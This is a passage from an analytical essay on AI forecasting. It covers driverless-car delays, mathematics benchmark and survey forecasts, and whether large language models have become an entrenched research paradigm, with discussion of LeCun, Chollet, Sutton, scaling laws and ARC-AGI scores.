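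Unusual driving situations are easy to overlook and take a long time to deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in a million miles. A car would then meet one every 1,000 miles on average, which is far too often to do without a driver. But a car that couldn't handle any of them would still complete a 100-mile demonstration nine times out of ten. Waymo had driven 5 million miles on public roads by March 2018, so its engineers would have seen each kind only about five times, and solving one would have removed a thousandth of the problem.

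Proving that the cars are safe also takes a long time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the probability of no deaths in n miles would be e to the power −1.09n ÷ 100 million. This falls to 5 per cent when

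n = 3.0 × 100 million ÷ 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo's total reached about that distance only in 2026, and any deaths along the way raise the requirement.

Remote staff can handle rare situations as long as too many do not happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

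Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles. The cars therefore probably need help much less often than he reported, unless staff answer most requests without the car stopping. Even so, the stops add up for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, and paying the remote staff reduces the savings from not paying drivers.

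Neither money nor driving experience alone removed the difficulty. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, then suspended its service in 2023 after a car dragged an injured pedestrian and the company was not open about it. Tesla had data from billions of miles driven by its customers, but did not remove the safety staff from its Austin taxis until January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla uruchamia usługę robotaksówek w San Antonio*. Tesla also uses fewer kinds of sensor than Waymo, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of the data.

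### Mathematics tests that fell early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a prize contest on the forecasting website Hypermind to predict AI test scores. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best program at the time solved about 7 per cent of them, while a doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics had scored 40 per cent.

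| Date | Forecast score | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2025 | 52% | Over 95% on a standard sample of the problems |

Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, achieved the 2022 score. It wrote out its reasoning step by step and solved 34 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. When Google had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 50 per cent. The forecasters had not expected a score like that until three years later. They had to allow for gains from larger models, better training text and new ways of using a model, and these gains multiplied together.

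Two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI also underestimated its progress. Around the end of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a program would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, though a single event does not prove that 8 per cent was wrong.

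Failures matter less in a benchmark test than on the road. Minerva set a record while getting half of its problems wrong, but a driverless taxi that failed at half of all junctions would be useless. Test scores can therefore rise quickly while the failures that matter to customers remain. Developers can also use problems similar to those in a well-known test to improve a program, so it may be less capable elsewhere than its high score suggests.

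### What researchers expected

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2022 it put the same questions to a mostly new group. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared their predicted dates for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023.

The 352 respondents to the 2016 survey did well. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than their median date and six that came later or were overdue. The respondents correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. The split is less even than the count suggests, because his table for the second survey lists two of the six early milestones as not yet reached. Most of the early milestones involved text or code, while the overdue ones included a physical task, folding laundry.

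The 2022 group appears to have done much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median dates and none came later. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

However, this comparison could count a milestone as early but not as late, because none of the 2022 dates had passed when Alexander graded them. A fairer test uses the year by which respondents gave a milestone only a 10 per cent chance of success. If their probabilities had been accurate, about three of the 32 milestones would have come before that year, but eight did. Three of the nine early milestones had already happened when the survey went out, which may have confused people, and ChatGPT accounts for five of the others. The respondents clearly missed one large advance, but this is weaker evidence that they underestimate progress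 in general.

AI Impacts also asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. One version of the question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about machines that could do so in every occupation. It repeated both versions in 2023, with 2,778 respondents.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
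| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2016 the dates in the two columns were 77 years apart, though they should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 2023 respondents put the date for every task thirteen years earlier than respondents had only a year before, which suggests that ChatGPT changed their minds. But the wording of the question still affected the forecasts several times as much as that year's developments did.

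People who forecast as a hobby or profession are more practised. Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, has two popular questions about general AI. The easier one, "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a school-leaving examination, play a video game and hold a conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's. In 2022 the forecast date for that question moved earlier by more than ten years, and in 2026 it moved later again.

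Metaculus forecasters have a fairly good record on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, of which 56 were about AI. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by an average of 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 points on those about AI. Its advantage on AI questions was therefore 70 per cent of its overall advantage, though Alexander describes it as about half. Most of those questions concerned the next few months or years, so the scores are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of human-level AI decades ahead.

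### Does past over-optimism count against today's forecasts?

A common argument holds that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, so today's forecasts of human-level AI are probably too early as well. It depends on two premises:

- Past forecasts of human-level AI came out too early.
- Whatever made those forecasters too optimistic affects today's forecasters about as much.

The first premise is true of the best-known forecasts made before 1973, but not of most answers to Michie's survey. The second is much weaker. Muehlhauser concluded from several histories of the field that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and few discussed it as a medium-term prospect. He quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that older researchers had learned from their failed schedules and later warned younger colleagues not to claim too much.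 In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune magazine that the struggle for funding had once forced the field into "ever-increasing exaggeration", and that he feared it would happen again.

This evidence has a gap, because Muehlhauser found no expert survey on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. Researchers may have stayed optimistic without saying so publicly. But if the old optimism had continued unchanged, the histories should contain more failed forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s than anyone has found.

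The mathematics forecasts more directly contradict the second premise, that people who predict AI progress always err towards optimism. Steinhardt's forecasters expected far too little of Minerva. A forecaster who had moved every date later to correct for the optimism of the 1960s would have done even worse.

Defenders of the argument can reply that driverless cars are a better comparison than tests, since human-level AI would have to work reliably in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reply to anyone who forecasts human-level AI by extrapolating test scores. It does not justify discounting all forecasts, because the people who were most wrong about driverless cars were selling them. Ford and Uber had investors to impress and rivals to keep up with, whereas a researcher who fills in a survey gains nothing from giving an early date. Heads of AI companies who give dates for human-level AI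 have much the same incentives as the car makers, so their dates deserve more suspicion than a survey's.

The companies building driverless cars had plenty of money and adequate computers, but too little experience of rare situations. They might have saved a year or two by sharing their records of them, but most of the delay came from executives who mistook a good demonstration for a nearly finished product.

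## Whether large language models are a new entrenched paradigm

Most of the money in AI now goes to scaling, which means training larger language models on more text with more computation. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Some well-known researchers complain that scaling takes so much of the field's money, talent and hardware that too little is left for better approaches.

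AI research has become concentrated in industry. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, compared with 11 per cent in 2010. Companies also hired about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Chip makers now design for transformers, so a rival approach that needs different hardware starts at a disadvantage.

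But people also crowd into an approach when it works, so the critics have to show that better ones are being neglected.

### What LeCun and Chollet would build

Yann LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. His program would learn from video how the world behaves, and plan by trying out actions in its own model of the world. It would predict only what matters, such as whether a car approaching a junction will turn, and ignore details such as how the leaves move on the trees.

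In talks from 2023, LeCun also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each piece of text has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then

P(answer still right after n pieces) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1 per cent, the formula gives 37 per cent after 100 pieces and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. It assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Newer models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and they often notice an error and go back, so the formula does not set a general limit.

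LeCun's argument about data is better. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes. A large language model learns from a similar amount of text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what children learn about the physical world. But people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent on far less data. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on his approach, and it raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

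François Chollet, then at Google, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level AI by perhaps five to ten years. He said OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their methods, and the excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He also said that AI had a thousand times fewer researchers in 2015 or 2016 but moved faster because they explored more directions. His figure of a thousand is far too high, since attendance at the main machine-learning conference grew about fourfold, from nearly 4,000 in 2015 to about 16,000 in 2023.

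Chollet favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. If 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7, the program might be "double, then add one". The search faces a combinatorial explosion, since 100 building blocks allow 10 billion five-step programs. Chollet proposes using a neural network to suggest which blocks to try. If it narrowed each step to three blocks, only 243 programs would remain. He left Google to found Ndea, a laboratory that combines the two methods, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports.

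### "The Bitter Lesson" and its author's doubts

Richard Sutton is an unexpected critic, because supporters of scaling often quote his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay argues that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed. On that assumption, the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. But computing keeps getting cheaper, the built-in knowledge stops helping, and eventually a program that uses search or learning on a much larger scale overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

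The history of these fields broadly supports Sutton's argument, but he overstates it when he writes that using computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". Chess programs needed pruning and carefully tuned scores as well as fast machines. Harpy, the winner of ARPA's speech competition in the 1970s, relied on hand-written knowledge, although Sutton writes that statistical methods won.

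In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton disputed that language models are the greatest success of his "bitter lesson", although they look like it. He accepted that the models use massive computation, but said they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they are trained on. They may therefore reach the limits of that text and perform worse than systems that get new data from their own experience. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032.

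Sutton wants an agent that has a goal and never stops learning. One part chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, a third interprets what the agent senses, and a fourth predicts what each action will do. The agent improves its estimates by temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + next estimate − old estimate),

where α is a step size. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50 per cent chance of winning, captures a rook, and now puts the chance at 70 per cent. With α at 0.1 and no reward until the game ends, its estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. It has learned from the capture without waiting for the result. A language model's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed once training ends, whatever happens in its conversations.

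Sutton's criticism of language models is consistent with his essay, because he thinks they depend on human knowledge as the early chess programs did. But his alternative has not produced a general agent. He told Patel that no existing method is good at applying what it learns in one situation to another, which is a problem for his own approach too. He also described the essay's lesson as an observation about seventy years of research that need not hold for the next seventy.

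### The defence of scaling

Defenders of scaling can point to a return that they can calculate in advance. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pieces of training text. The 1.69 is error that no model of this kind can remove. To halve the rest, a developer needs about 7.7 times the weights and 12 times the text, or some 90 times the computation. (A later re-analysis by Epoch AI suggests nearer 50.) The returns diminish quickly, but they are predictable, and investors in a rival approach have nothing comparable. The formula does not reveal what a model with a given error will be able to do.

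Patel defended language models as a starting point for learning by trial and error. A program that begins with random words will never solve an Olympiad problem, so it will never earn a reward to learn from. One that has imitated human text will solve some problems and can improve from there. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

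Sutton answered that researchers can always start with human knowledge in principle, but in practice they get locked into it. The history of Go counts against this claim. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat a leading professional in 2016. Within two years DeepMind replaced it with AlphaZero, which used no human games and played better.

### What the AAAI survey measured

Many researchers share the critics' doubts about scaling. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, published a report by 24 experts, along with a survey of 475 people. According to TechSpot, 76 per cent of respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to human-level AI.

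The survey question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", which covers more than language models. Probably well under 475 people answered it, because participants chose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and its percentages for the ethics questions are consistent with about 160 respondents. About two thirds of the participants worked in universities, according to The Decoder. Few universities can afford to train a leading model, which may make their researchers more independent or just less familiar with the latest results.

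The answers show doubt that scaling is enough, though someone with that doubt could still think scaling should get most of the money for now. Researchers in an entrenched paradigm usually defend it, so the answers suggest that any entrenchment is in the spending rather than in people's beliefs.

### Scores on Chollet's puzzles

Chollet designed a test, ARC, to show what language models lack. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles are new, so memorised answers should not help. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, scored zero. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered over a million dollars in prizes, and Knoop expected the test to remain unbeaten for years. Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent within a spending limit and 88 per cent with far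 more computation, though neither attempt followed the prize rules.

Harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has more complex grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | Best language models | Under 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
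| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | April 2026 | Best language models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The April figure comes from Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and the July figures come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The winner of the 2025 prize contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent, but this is not comparable with the results above because entrants had limited computing power and could not use outside models.

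A harness is the software that passes a model each puzzle and manages its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard harness lets a model choose which notes to keep, and that the run cost $26,000. The 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing companies, because the standard harness does not favour any of them. Both September results are from the same model, so the difference between them does not reflect progress over time. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

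These scores are awkward for Chollet. In late 2025 he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". In April 2026, according to Semafor, he said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards human-level AI. Five months later the best score on the standard harness was over sixty times higher. Chollet can still argue that the improvement came from something other than pretraining.

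### Reasoning and tools: the same paradigm or a new one?

Since 2024 developers have added a second kind of training. The model makes many attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, Sutton's own subject, although people still choose the problems and the learning stops when training ends. The models also use tools, for example by writing a program, running it and reading the result.

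Some of this resembles what the critics wanted. In 2024 Chollet described one contestant's method, which retrained a small language model on each puzzle, as a form of program synthesis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbols as well as neural networks, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he felt vindicated by Astra's notes. In one game Astra recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts in a compact code. The founders of symbolic AI would recognise the code, but they expected programmers to write it, whereas Astra wrote its own. Marcus cautions that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

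Developers still pretrain transformers, so in Kuhn's terms the methods have mostly stayed, but the model problem has shifted from predicting text to solving tasks with checkable answers. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, said in November 2025 that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research was beginning. The research programme seems to have partly changed while the companies and chips have stayed the same. Researchers in the dominant approach have adopted their rivals' ideas within a few years, whereas symbolic AI researchers ignored neural networks for much longer.

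### What studies of science have measured

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested whether established researchers keep new ideas out. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing each one's subfields with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8 per cent more. Their papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had controlled grants or journals, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly without anyone blocking them.

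Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent received 1.5 per cent of the citations. When it produced 100,000 a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent received 5.7 per cent. Chu and Evans argue that researchers with too many papers to read rely on the well-known ones, which makes it harder for a new idea to gain attention.

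Two studies give more direct evidence about AI. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compared the topics of AI papers over time and found that their diversity had stopped growing. It also found that papers from companies were less varied than those from universities, but more influential. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch and colleagues, 2021) traced which benchmark datasets machine-learning researchers used and found that datasets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

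These results make some entrenchment in AI likely, because the field is large, fashionable and dependent on a few companies. They do not show how much harm it does. An increase of 8 per cent in outsiders' papers is modest, and famous papers may be cited often because they are useful. The studies of AI also predate ChatGPT.

### Telling entrenchment from success

Some signs should distinguish an entrenched approach from one that has earned its position. The table uses them to compare symbolic AI around 1975 with language models in 2026.

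| Sign | Symbolic AI, about 1975 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on problems that critics chose | Little beyond small demonstrations | Rapid on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Money for rivals | Little from ARPA, the main sponsor | Billions for companies with famous founders |
| What students learn | Leading textbooks left out neural networks | Courses also cover reinforcement learning and probability |
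| Use of rivals' ideas | Rare | Common |
| Paying customers | Almost none | Many |
| Openness about methods and failures | Methods published, often poorly explained | Leading companies keep many methods secret |

Symbolic AI looks entrenched by five of the six signs, and language models by only the last, secrecy. Secrecy matters because outsiders cannot learn from failures they never hear about. Chollet said in 2024 that large laboratories had tried his puzzles, done badly and not published the results.

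The row on money is also less reassuring than it looks. LeCun and Sutskever could raise money because they were already famous. Paul Werbos, who had the missing method in the 1970s, was a doctoral student, and a student like him today would not appear in news about funding rounds.

A fairer test compares a rival with a transformer on the same data and computation. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a different network design, and reported that it matched transformers twice its size in small trials. Within four months the company AI21 had released a much larger model that combined the two designs. So one promising rival did get a larger trial, though Mamba, like transformers, predicts text and runs on the same chips. The case for entrenchment would be stronger if a method repeatedly won such comparisons and still could not get the computers for a larger trial.

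### Could there be another winter?

Heavy spending on one approach also puts the whole field at risk if investors lose patience. In June 2024 David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital estimated how much revenue would justify the chips that companies were buying. He took Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year, doubled them to cover buildings and electricity, and doubled them again so that the companies renting the computers could make a profit. The result was $600 billion a year, far more than AI products earned at the time. Spending has grown much since then, and companies have borrowed to pay for some of it. Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

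The last boom collapsed when expert systems proved too costly for most customers. Language models have a much broader market. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Most of them paid nothing, but a product that so many people use is unlikely to disappear. The companies spending the most on AI also have profitable businesses in advertising, software and online shopping. So a sharp fall in investment is quite possible, but a full AI winter seems less likely.

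A fall in investment would probably slow progress on language models more than the crash of 1987 slowed research, because each advance now needs so much computation. It might help rival approaches by freeing up researchers and cheap computers, but scarcer grants would hurt those approaches too, as they did after 1987.

Large language models lead the field mostly because of their results, and nobody has yet shown that a better method is being held back only by a lack of money. Concentrating on them may still be delaying progress in ways that will become visible only later, so spending a few per cent of the funding on untried approaches would be a cheap precaution.
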